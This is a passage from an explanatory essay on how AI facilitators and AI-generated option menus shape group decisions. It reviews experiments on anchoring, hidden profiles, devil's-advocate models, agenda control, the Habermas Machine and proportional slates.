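The allocations groups agreed on did change. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The larger drop is about a sixth of the 33 per cent each charity would get in an even split. In the first study, groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without AI, but that comparison is weaker because the groups without AI came from the other study.

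Parisi and colleagues call their analysis of these shifts exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 possible comparisons, which increases the risk of a chance finding. However, both shifts had p-values below 0.001, and chance alone would produce at least one that low in fewer than 2 per cent of such sets. The test also assumes independent observations. Three people who have just agreed on a split are not independent, so if the analysis counted them separately, the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply.

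Parisi and colleagues propose anchoring as the mechanism. Facilitators often restated the splits that members had suggested, and the researchers think this turned unusual proposals into reference points or made them seem more legitimate. Shifts also tended to be larger for charities on which unaided groups varied more. This explanation comes from reading transcripts, and the experiment did not compare facilitators that restated proposals with facilitators that didn't.

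One transcript from the first study shows how it could happen. A member proposed 40 per cent for each of two animal charities and 20 per cent for orphans. Another had given the animal charities 50 per cent each, but was willing to change. Gemini restated both splits, and nine seconds later the first member offered to raise the animal charities to 50 per cent each. Gemini then proposed 50/50/0, and everyone accepted. All three members had preferred the animal charities from the start, though, so they might have agreed on this split without Gemini.

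In another transcript, GPT-5 mini, the facilitator, offered something very like an option menu before anyone had proposed a split. Its three labelled options were an equal division, one for "urgent need" and one for "prevention & long-term". One member replied "option b". Another wanted 40 per cent for children, 40 for Sudan and 20 for the rainforest, but picked option C, which had the same numbers in a different order and gave the rainforest 40. The member later said that the rainforest should get 20, but the facilitator still counted the member's figure as 40 in its next proposed compromise, and time ran out without agreement. This is a single conversation, but it shows how a lettered list can replace a person's actual view with the nearest option.

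Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator. In written comments, 90 people who favoured the summarising version and 106 who favoured the principles version mentioned inclusion, for example that it "made sure everyone was heard". People who preferred no facilitator did not mention it. Yet average ratings for feeling heard were no higher with a facilitator, and members' messages were no more evenly distributed. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. Counting messages is a crude test, since a summary can give a quiet member's single message more weight without changing the count, but participants' own ratings show no gain either.

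The facilitators could not add or remove a charity, so the experiment tested only how a model shifts judgement among fixed options. A facilitator that also chose the options would have more influence, and members who judged the process by how inclusive it seemed might not notice the difference.

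## How a shared list can lead a group to agree too early

Most groups in the charity experiment ended close to full agreement, with or without an AI facilitator. Agreement lets a group act, but a group converges prematurely when it agrees on an option before examining the alternatives or the information its members hold. The cooperative would converge prematurely if it chose the guest room because three people had praised it, before a carpenter with tools to give away could mention the workshop.

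### Hidden profiles

Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. In these tasks, the best option becomes clear only when members pool facts that each holds privately.

Suppose three members of the cooperative must choose between a guest room and a workshop, and every advantage in the table counts equally.

| Advantage | Option | Who knows it |
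|---|---|---|
| Members' relatives visit often | Guest room | All three |
| Nearby hotels are expensive | Guest room | All three |
| The room has suitable wiring | Workshop | The electrician |
| The city gives grants for workshops | Workshop | The treasurer |
| Free tools are available | Workshop | The carpenter |

Each member knows the same two advantages of the guest room and a different advantage of the workshop, so all three start out preferring the guest room. The workshop is the better choice because it has three advantages in total, but if they voted straight away, they would unanimously choose the guest room.

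Talking first often doesn't help, because groups spend more time discussing what everyone knows than what only one person knows. This is the common-knowledge effect, and part of it is chance. If each member has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning each fact they know, each advantage of the guest room, which everyone knows, has a 78 per cent chance of coming up. Each advantage of the workshop, which only one member knows, has a 40 per cent chance, and the chance that all three come up is only 6 per cent.

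Members' preferences make this worse. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), people are more likely to share information that supports the option they already favour. The carpenter, who prefers the guest room at this point, may see no reason to bring up the tools. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people discount information that conflicts with their first preference and find information more persuasive when others confirm it. All three members can confirm that relatives visit, but only the electrician can vouch for the wiring.

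### Why a menu could have the same effect

No experiment described here has tested whether an AI menu strengthens the common-knowledge effect, so what follows is an inference. When the assistant posts its menu in the group chat, everyone reads the same four options and the same reasons for them. Any of the 12 members can bring up the guest room, and the others will recognise it. Only three members are likely to argue for the workshop, and perhaps only one of them knows the best argument for it. The listed options therefore come up more often and get more confirmation, so one of them is likely to become the early favourite. Once most members have spoken in its favour, the meeting may end before anyone makes the case for the workshop.

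Private menus could also lead a group to agree too early, without anyone noticing. If three members each consult the same assistant before the meeting, all three may propose a guest room. The others would probably think the three had reached the same conclusion independently, and give it more weight than a single suggestion deserves.

This inference could be wrong in several ways. Hidden-profile research is about facts concerning a known set of options, whereas a menu mainly supplies the options. Members may also trust an assistant's reasons less than a neighbour's. And a menu could delay agreement, because a group that would otherwise consider only one solution, like most of Nutt's managers, would have at least three alternatives to its favourite.

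### Two experiments with different results

Two large experiments have tested whether an AI facilitator helps groups with hidden profiles. In both, the model was given the discussion but not the members' information sheets.

Alsobay and colleagues had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, and each member saw only some of them. If each positive fact counts as one point and each negative fact as minus one, Eldoron scored 6 on the full set of facts, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on the facts each member saw, Myloria came first, with 3 points to Eldoron's 1 or 2.

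The groups had ten minutes to discuss the cities in a text chat. Some had no facilitator, some saw a single reminder to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as the facilitator. The model posted a message every 90 seconds. Its instructions were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons.

Groups with the model mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of groups with the model, compared with 39 per cent of those without a facilitator. Yet only 23 per cent of groups with the model chose Eldoron, compared with 31 per cent without a facilitator, 30 per cent with a human facilitator and 21 per cent with the reminder. These differences were not statistically significant.

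The extra facts rarely changed which city came out ahead. If groups had added up the facts they mentioned, 63 per cent of those with the model would have chosen Eldoron, barely more than the 60 per cent of those without a facilitator. In practice, their choice between the two cities depended much more on what they had said about Myloria, the initial favourite, than on what they had said about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members' first impressions shaped how they used the later facts, although the experiment was not designed to prove this.

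Córdova and colleagues had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The candidates had ratings on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. The table shows who could see those ratings.

| "Exceptional" ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
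| Seen only by participant 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Seen only by participant 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Seen only by participant 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each participant's own information favoured a different candidate, and participant 1 started with the right one.

The facilitator ran on GPT-5. As new messages came in, the model separately scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for a rival candidate when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the model wrote the message for that intervention. In a third of the groups everyone saw the messages, in another third each member had a private facilitator, and the rest had no facilitator.

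With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 per cent) voted unanimously for the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6 per cent) without one.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the two experiments disagree. Based on their published results, the rough 95 per cent interval for the AI facilitator's effect runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, and from 7 to 41 points better in Córdova and colleagues' experiment when both kinds of facilitator are combined.

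### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between the studies is the groups' initial preferences. In Alsobay and colleagues' study, all five members of each group initially leaned towards the same wrong city, so nobody had a reason to argue for Eldoron. Córdova and colleagues' groups began with a disagreement, and one member already favoured the right candidate. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that a shared wrong preference would have made their task harder.

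The experiments also counted success differently. Alsobay and colleagues used the decision reported by a majority of members as the group's decision, while Córdova and colleagues required all three members to vote for the best candidate. A facilitator could therefore raise a group's score on the second measure just by helping its members to agree. Córdova and colleagues' odds ratios imply the following numbers of unanimous groups, out of 46 in each condition.

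| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from more groups reaching agreement. Groups that agreed were only slightly more likely to be right, and slightly more groups overall agreed on a wrong candidate. Reaching agreement more often is still useful to a group that needs everyone's consent, and these participants had a reason to want it, since they earned a bonus only for a unanimous correct vote. But the results are weaker evidence that the model made groups examine their alternatives than the headline figures suggest. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, a facilitator could do little to increase agreement, because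 all five members reported the same decision in 254 of the 281 groups.

Better sharing of information may have contributed too. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not significantly higher, yet they did just as well. When the discussion had given at most one member enough facts to identify the best candidate, 25 of 56 facilitated groups chose that candidate unanimously, compared with 6 of 28 groups without a facilitator. The model may have helped the one member with a good case persuade the others, but that comparison is exploratory.

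GPT-5 is a more capable model than GPT-4o, and it wrote when the conversation seemed to need a message instead of at fixed intervals. The instructions for the shared facilitator also listed the attributes that each participant had private information about, so GPT-5 could ask participant 1 about teaching even though it couldn't see the candidates' ratings. An assistant in the cooperative's chat, by contrast, would not know that the electrician had checked the wiring.

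Because all these things changed together, the two experiments cannot show which mattered most. Córdova and colleagues also excluded 48 groups, mostly because a member never cast a final vote. This could have affected the comparison if the facilitator influenced who stayed to the end.

A third experiment was less encouraging. For a master's thesis, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, Hsu (2026) added an AI agent to chats among three people working on a hidden profile. When the agent only asked questions, members disclosed more private information but made worse decisions, apparently because they had more to keep track of. When it only pulled the discussion together, members liked it but did not share enough to decide better. Combining the two functions offset some of these drawbacks, but the groups whose agent did not intervene made the most accurate decisions.

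All three experiments gave groups a fixed set of options, so none tested whether AI shrinks the set, and they are only indirectly relevant to menus. If all 12 members of the cooperative leaned towards the guest room after reading the menu, they would be in much the same position as Alsobay and colleagues' groups, and prompting everyone to speak might change little. If the three members who supported the workshop still preferred it, the cooperative would be more like Córdova and colleagues' groups, with somebody ready to argue for the alternative.

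### Arguing against the favourite

A devil's advocate argues against the option a group favours to test it. Córdova and colleagues included this role in their facilitator, but most participants also received summaries, so the role's separate effect is unknown.

Human groups have used devil's advocates for decades. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed freely. They also had more personal friction (affective conflict), which could make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may be smaller when the profile is more deeply hidden, which is when a group most needs help.

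People who play devil's advocate may argue poorly for a position they don't hold, and may worry that the group will reject them. A language model can take the role without putting friendships at risk. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, tested a model in this role in groups that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction, and then the group saw one from an AI system. The system's predictions were right 66 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent for a type of defendant left out of its training data.

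GPT-3.5-turbo then challenged either the system's prediction or the group's majority view. When it challenged the prediction and replied to members' arguments, groups became better at judging when to rely on the system. Challenging the majority had no significant effect.

This suggests that a group with a menu may benefit more from questioning the list than from questioning the group's favourite item on it. The evidence is thin because the task had only two possible answers and the model is now old. But Chiang and colleagues had a good reason to target the AI system's advice, since their earlier experiment had found that groups relied too heavily on AI predictions more often than individuals did. They suggest that some members may anchor on the recommendation while others go along to fit in or avoid an argument.

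Participants whose devil's advocate challenged the AI system and answered their arguments made the best decisions, but gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. Because participants' impressions were a poor guide to what worked, the results of *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) are hard to interpret. In that experiment, 12 groups of four chose between a stable, an ambitious and a compromise option. They were more satisfied with both the process and the outcome when GPT-4o posted counterarguments after every eight messages, but the study did not measure whether they chose well.

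An AI devil's advocate also shares a weakness with human ones. An assigned advocate cannot accurately represent views that nobody has expressed, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, a study of support for members under pressure from a majority. Córdova and colleagues instructed the model to choose a rival from the existing candidates. In the cooperative, a similar model might argue for the playroom over the guest room, but it couldn't know about the carpenter's tools. It could slow agreement on a listed option and still leave out the workshop.

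### Who controls the agenda

A list can affect the result even when members have shared everything they know and nobody changes their mind. Agenda power is the influence of deciding which options a group votes on and in what order.

Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda when a large flying club was about to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting, and they had preferences of their own. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine concluded from their committee research that controlling the agenda can sometimes be enough on its own to control a group's decision. They did not yet know how wide a range of circumstances this covered, or exactly why it worked.

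A simple example shows how the order of votes can matter. Suppose the cooperative's 12 members fall into three equal groups with these preferences:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Guest room | Office | Playroom |
| Four | Office | Playroom | Guest room |
| Four | Playroom | Guest room | Office |

If members vote on two options at a time, the guest room beats the office, the office beats the playroom, and the playroom beats the guest room, each by eight votes to four. Suppose the chair follows the order of the menu and starts with the guest room against the office. The guest room wins, but then loses to the playroom. If the assistant had listed the playroom first and the office second, the office would have won that vote and then lost to the guest room. Whichever option comes last wins, although nobody's preferences have changed.

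Such circular preferences may be uncommon. If one option would beat each of the others in a direct vote, it wins whatever the order of the votes, as long as members vote for what they really prefer. But if the workshop would have beaten every other option, leaving it off the list would still change the result.

Near-duplicates can change the result too. Suppose a menu lists a playroom, a games room and a guest room. Seven members want somewhere for children to play, and five want a guest room. With one vote each, the seven might split four to three between the playroom and the games room, and the guest room would win with five. Yet if all seven would accept either room for children, either one would beat the guest room by seven to five in a direct vote.

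Splitting an option can therefore make it seem more important during discussion, as splitting a branch did in the fault-tree experiments, and still cause it to lose the vote. Merging the duplicates before the vote or letting members vote for every option they find acceptable would prevent this.

People also use agenda power deliberately when they have it. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy ran a laboratory experiment in which committees voted one at a time on a known series of proposals. Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals, even when nobody on the committee had chosen the order. Chairs who controlled the order used it for personal advantage. Other members rarely punished this, because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

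An assistant's list could give early items a similar advantage without anyone intending it, though an informal discussion offers fewer opportunities to trade votes than a series of separate proposals. The list can also hide a person's influence. Jannach and colleagues do not want an assistant to judge which options deserve a group's attention, but in practice whoever writes the request makes some of that judgement. A chair who wants a guest room could ask what would be most useful for visitors, or request several lists and read out the one they prefer. The members would hear only that the list came from an AI, and might assume that nobody in the room had influenced it.

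## How minority views are lost or kept when AI compiles the options

The cooperative's chair could give up some of this influence by having all 12 members write privately to the assistant, which would then build the menu from their messages. Members would not have to speak up in a meeting to get their ideas considered. But the menu would still have room for only four of the nine ideas, and whether it includes the workshop depends on how the assistant turns the 12 messages into four options.

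### From 12 messages to four options

A minority view is an option or reason that only a few members hold, whether or not it is correct. It can disappear at four points.

The assistant first summarises what members wrote. Suppose one member wants a workshop because she repairs furniture for her neighbours and has nowhere to do it. If the assistant summarises this as "space for hobbies", it leaves out both the workshop and her reason for wanting one.

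The assistant then merges similar messages and, like a person chairing a meeting, could mistake the workshop for a version of the office. Merging can also help a minority. Requests for a workbench, a bicycle repair stand and a pottery wheel seem unrelated until somebody combines them into a proposal for a workshop.

Minority views can also be lost at the last two points, when the assistant ranks the options and cuts the list to length. Suppose nine members would each accept a guest room, an office, a playroom or a library, while the other three would accept only a workshop. If the assistant ranks options by how many members would approve, the first four get nine approvals each and the workshop gets three. A four-item menu then leaves out the only option a quarter of the members would accept, even if the assistant understood every message.

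Counting first choices would give a different menu. The workshop would have three votes and be certain of a place, because the other nine votes are too few to give four rival options three each. The choice between these two ways of counting may look technical, and members would probably never hear about it.

### What summaries leave out

Most of the direct evidence concerns summarising. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and how AI had changed people's lives. Language models summarised each set, and a separate judge model scored from 0 to 1 how well a summary represented each person's opinion.

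The researchers defined minorities in two ways. In the first, people counted as a minority if they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. In the second, software turned each opinion into a vector and picked out the most unusual ones. It compared opinions on tariffs only with others that took the same side, and opinions on AI only with others on the same topic. The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored than the rest.

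| Definition of minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their opinion was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions with unusual text | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Minority opinions scored lower for every model under the first definition and for most models under the second. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority groups does not explain the gaps.

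These gaps are modest. On the five-point scale people used to rate summaries for training the judge, 0.08 is about two thirds of a point and 0.02 about a sixth. The gaps were also similar across models. When Zhu and colleagues extended the second method to ten questions with 300 opinions each, all 18 models had average gaps between 0.031 and 0.040. The models ranged from a very small one to GPT-5, so using a more capable model may not solve the problem.

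Two things limit what the result shows. The judge's representativeness scores correlated at only about 0.5 with people's ratings. An opinion with unusual text is also almost bound to score lower, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions has to stay closer to the common ones. The second result therefore shows that unusual opinions lose more representation when opinions are compressed, but not that the models treated them unfairly.

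The two definitions also picked out mostly different people, with less than 10 per cent overlap. For example, one person with an unusual opinion used AI to help ferment kombucha, while one who felt in the minority was unsure what tariffs would do. The workshop's three supporters are not much like either, because they share a clear request and the assistant has only 12 messages to read. Their idea is probably easier to keep in a summary but more at risk when the assistant ranks the options and cuts the list.

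### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for compiling a group's views is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes a statement that a group with differing opinions can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. The procedure for each question took about 15 minutes:

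1. Each member privately writes an opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. Members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
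6. Members privately criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their critiques to write revised versions.
7. Members rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, who had received some training and a financial incentive. Outside raters found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of statement included the minority view.

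To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues placed each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched the group statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. The researchers think the initial statements appealed to the majority, which prompted critiques from the minority, and that the revisions took these into account. This suggests that a group should be able to object to a draft menu before using it.

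Giving the minority's position more weight in the statement did not mean that more people adopted it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The measure of weight also suits a question with two sides better than a list of options. For example, a statement in favour of "a flexible room for work and hobbies" might fall between the cooperative's positions without giving anyone a workshop.

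### Objections to the method

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the minority gets extra weight only on average. The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. In their example, a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it and members see the neutral ones as interchangeable.

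They propose a guarantee called the proportional veto core. A group T of the n members can block a statement if they all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. That share must be greater than

$$1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

Three of the cooperative's 12 members could block an idea if they all preferred the same three quarters of the alternatives to it. If the nine ideas were the only alternatives, they would all have to rank the same seven others above it. The three could therefore avoid the uses they liked least, but they could not use the veto to add a workshop to the menu. In tests on simulated preferences, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that did badly by this standard.

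Several of the machine's developers assess its limits in Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. The system avoids drafting the same statement twice, but has no other mechanism to make the candidate statements diverse or representative. All of them could therefore leave out the workshop, in which case a fair vote would do little for its supporters.

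The predicted rankings may also be wrong for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English, and their simulated votes would then count for the wrong statements. The assessment suggests showing members the predictions so they can correct them. In the original experiments, a small model trained on people's rankings worked better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model. Newer models may do better, but if the cooperative asks an ordinary assistant for "options everyone could support", the assistant would have neither that training nor a formal vote.

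The researchers tested only small groups, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the same method might produce short, bland statements for very large ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, then combining the tables' statements in stages. This would make the process easier to check, but it could lose views held by a scattered minority. If one person at every table wanted a workshop, each table might drop the idea as a lone request, even though 100 people wanted it.

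According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. The paper finds that critiques like this one share the view that people must not only endorse a statement but also be able to trace and contest how the system used their contributions. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, accept that AI-generated syntheses can help a group understand itself, but warn against making them binding. By that standard, a cooperative could use a compiled menu to start its discussion, but should not treat it as a record of what members have decided.

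### Seeking agreement or missing views

An assistant can also look for views that are missing from a discussion. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that does this with one that looks for agreement. In the experiment, 16 students in four groups discussed two contested Dutch climate policies: compulsory home energy improvements and more offshore wind power. Each group had one discussion with each kind of AI.

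The consensus version summarised the discussion and pointed out common ground. The diversity version compared the discussion with profiles drawn from a survey of more than 12,000 people, picked a missing perspective, and presented arguments and evidence for it. Both posted a message after every two and a half minutes of discussion.

Two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned with the consensus version, while most groups became more moderate with the diversity version. Participants found the diversity version better for understanding other opinions and the consensus version better for finding common ground.

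This fits the idea that summarising a one-sided discussion can strengthen the side that is already ahead. But with only four groups, one unusual conversation could change the result. The experiment had no discussions without AI, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not conclusive. Moving towards the middle is not necessarily an improvement, since a group may have good reasons for a strong view.

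The missing perspectives came from the survey rather than from silent members of the group. In the cooperative, a similar system might raise the concerns of a typical wheelchair user or night-shift worker, which could be useful if no member had thought of them. It would suggest the workshop only if the profiles happened to include someone who wanted one.

### When an AI passes on a minority's message

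Members may hesitate to express an unpopular view under their own name, and an assistant that compiles anonymous messages seems to solve this. Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea with members under pressure from a majority. The 96 participants formed 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer a cautious option and juniors a bolder one. Juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

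Every group made one decision without AI and another with one of two systems, both based on GPT-4o. One system posted its own counterarguments to the majority's view. The other did the same, but also let the junior send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about these messages. The table shows the juniors' average results, with ratings on seven-point scales.

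| | No AI | Counterarguments | Reworded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Psychological safety means feeling able to disagree without being punished for it. Juniors felt less safe when the AI reworded their messages, although the system was meant to protect them. Interviews suggest why. Some seniors paid little attention to the AI, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors then watched the group dismiss their argument without being able to defend it as their own. Two of the researchers conclude in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) that anonymity can protect people from social risk but also take away their sense of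 being heard.

The evidence that rewording increased participation is weaker. Juniors typed more but did not send more messages, and the increase in text was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither system gave juniors much more influence, since about 80 per cent of decisions followed the seniors' preference. The counterarguments made juniors more satisfied without changing who usually won, much as facilitators in the charity experiment seemed inclusive without making participation more equal.

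Only 12 juniors used each system, so these averages are uncertain. A compiled menu would also differ from these systems, because members would have less reason to dismiss the workshop as a machine's idea if the cooperative's assistant anonymised all 12 messages and everyone knew it. The risk of dismissal would be greater if the assistant mixed members' ideas with its own without showing which were which.

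Having an AI represent everyone creates a different inequality. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents represented simulated people in 5,947 discussions about how to divide a budget. These simulated people had more influence on the final budget if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating preferences in numbers also helped. If the same holds when an assistant compiles messages, a member who sends a detailed plan for a guest room could have more influence than three who each write "workshop, please".

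In a second experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people tried both being represented by an agent and taking part themselves in discussions where the other participants were AI agents. Most preferred to take part themselves. They still rated representation by an agent as fairer than giving their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone. The cooperative's assistant would be closer to the single model.

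### Proportional slates

A group can also protect minorities through the rule that decides which options go on the menu. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) develops such a rule for condensing many people's opinions into a short list, or slate, of statements. It extends social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to cases in which a language model can write new options.

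With n members and k places, any group of at least n/k members who agree has a claim to be represented. The cooperative has 12 members and four places, so the threshold is three, which the workshop's supporters just reach.

The exact rule matches every member to one option on the slate, with equal numbers matched to each option where possible. Let u_i(a) be how highly member i rates option a, and let ω(i) be the option matched to that member. A slate breaks the rule if, for every possible matching, there is a group S, an option a and a rating θ such that

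$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(a) \ge \theta \;\text{ and }\; u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \;\text{ for every } i \in S$$

Suppose the three supporters each rate the workshop 9 out of 10 and nothing else above 4. A menu of a guest room, an office, a playroom and a gym breaks the rule, because it matches all three to something they rate 4 or less although they all rate the workshop 9. To satisfy the rule, the menu has to include the workshop or something new that at least one of them rates just as highly.

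A slate that follows the rule always exists, and a simple procedure finds one. For the cooperative, it works like this:

1. For each possible option, look at the third-highest rating among the members who are still waiting for a match.
2. Add the option for which this rating is highest.
3. Match it to the three waiting members who rate it highest, and set them aside.
4. Repeat until the menu has four options.

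If the other nine members rate every option at 8 or below, the workshop goes on the menu first, because its third-highest rating is 9. The procedure works in general because it cannot pass over a group of three while all its members are waiting for a match. When the first of them is matched, the chosen option's third-highest rating must be at least as high as their shared favourite's. That member therefore rates the chosen option at least that highly, which meets the group's claim.

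In the full system, members describe their views in their own words rather than rating anything. A language model predicts their ratings and writes options to suit the members. It can therefore propose a workshop with space for woodwork, bicycle repair and pottery, even if three members each asked for only one of these. A count of first choices would have treated these as three separate requests.

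Fish and colleagues used the system to condense the views of 100 US residents on abortion policy into five statements, then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups. Of the new sample, 84 felt their statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is encouraging for such a divisive subject, although people judged statements of opinion, not courses of action they would have to live with.

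### What a proportional slate cannot guarantee

Groups smaller than the threshold are not guaranteed a place on the menu. If only one member wants a music room, that option may be left out, however good the idea is. A longer menu lowers the threshold. With six places, two members would be enough, but a single member would be guaranteed a place only on a menu of 12.

Even when a group reaches the threshold, the rule requires only one of its members to get a suitable option. If one of the workshop's supporters also rated the guest room 9, the slate could match that member to the guest room and leave out the workshop. The other two supporters might then have nothing they wanted.

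The guarantee also depends on accurate predictions. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, showed that a modified procedure still gives approximate protection when the model makes mistakes. As the errors grow, a group must be larger, or its members must be more poorly served, before the rule protects it. The workshop's supporters have only just enough members to qualify, so they could lose their place if the model misread one of their messages.

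Proportionality raises a further problem for large groups. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Giving each side a statement of equal length would be misleading, so their version of the rule gives the majority's opinion nine tenths of the space. That makes sense for a summary of opinion, but a menu needs to list each option only once. If nine members of the cooperative wanted a guest room, a strictly proportional menu would give them three of the four places, perhaps for three versions of the same room. It would be more useful to list the guest room once and give the other two places to ideas with fewer supporters.

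An option can be on the menu and still lose the vote. The cooperative can choose only one use for the room, and only three of its twelve members support the workshop. Listing the workshop would give them a chance to make their case, but they would still have to persuade four more members to win a majority.

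## When the menu arrives: before members think, before the screen, or after it

When an assistant compiles a group's messages, members have to write something before any list exists. An ordinary menu can arrive at any time, and its effect probably depends on the timing. The cooperative's chair might ask for one as soon as the room falls vacant, before anyone has thought about how to use it. Members might instead write down their nine ideas first, then read the menu and compare all the options together. Or they might already have cut their list to the guest room and the workshop when someone drafting the final proposal asks the assistant what else they could do.

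A menu that arrives before members think can change which ideas they have. If it arrives after they have thought but before the screen, it adds competitors to their existing ideas. After the screen, the comparison is over, so a new option may get no attention or may be added to the proposal without anyone weighing it against the others.

### Thinking first or asking first

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the first two cases in a study of 60 people who worked alone. Each participant listed arguments for a health claim, for example that excessive daytime sleepiness increases the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write at least three ideas before the software unlocked it. The ready-made prompts asked for four short ideas, so many participants probably saw something much like an option menu.

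People who started with the model submitted ideas that overlapped more with its suggestions, scoring 0.90 on a text-based measure compared with 0.65 for people who wrote first, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. People who wrote first felt more ownership of the result. They also submitted more ideas (5.6 against 3.9), although this difference just missed significance. The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the two groups.

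Some of the difference in overlap is almost built into the study's design. People who wrote first had at least three ideas they could not have copied from the model, and three is more than half of their average total. The overlap score also seems to rise with the number of suggestions a person requested, even if no single idea matches more closely. Because everyone had access to GPT-4, the study can't show whether people who wrote first were entirely free of its influence. The safest reading is that people keep many of the ideas they wrote down before consulting a model, which doesn't establish whether they think more freely afterwards.

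One participant who started with the model said its speed "makes me feel like there is no point in putting in the thought". That sounds more like a decision to leave the work to the assistant than like fixation, and writing first would at least postpone that decision.

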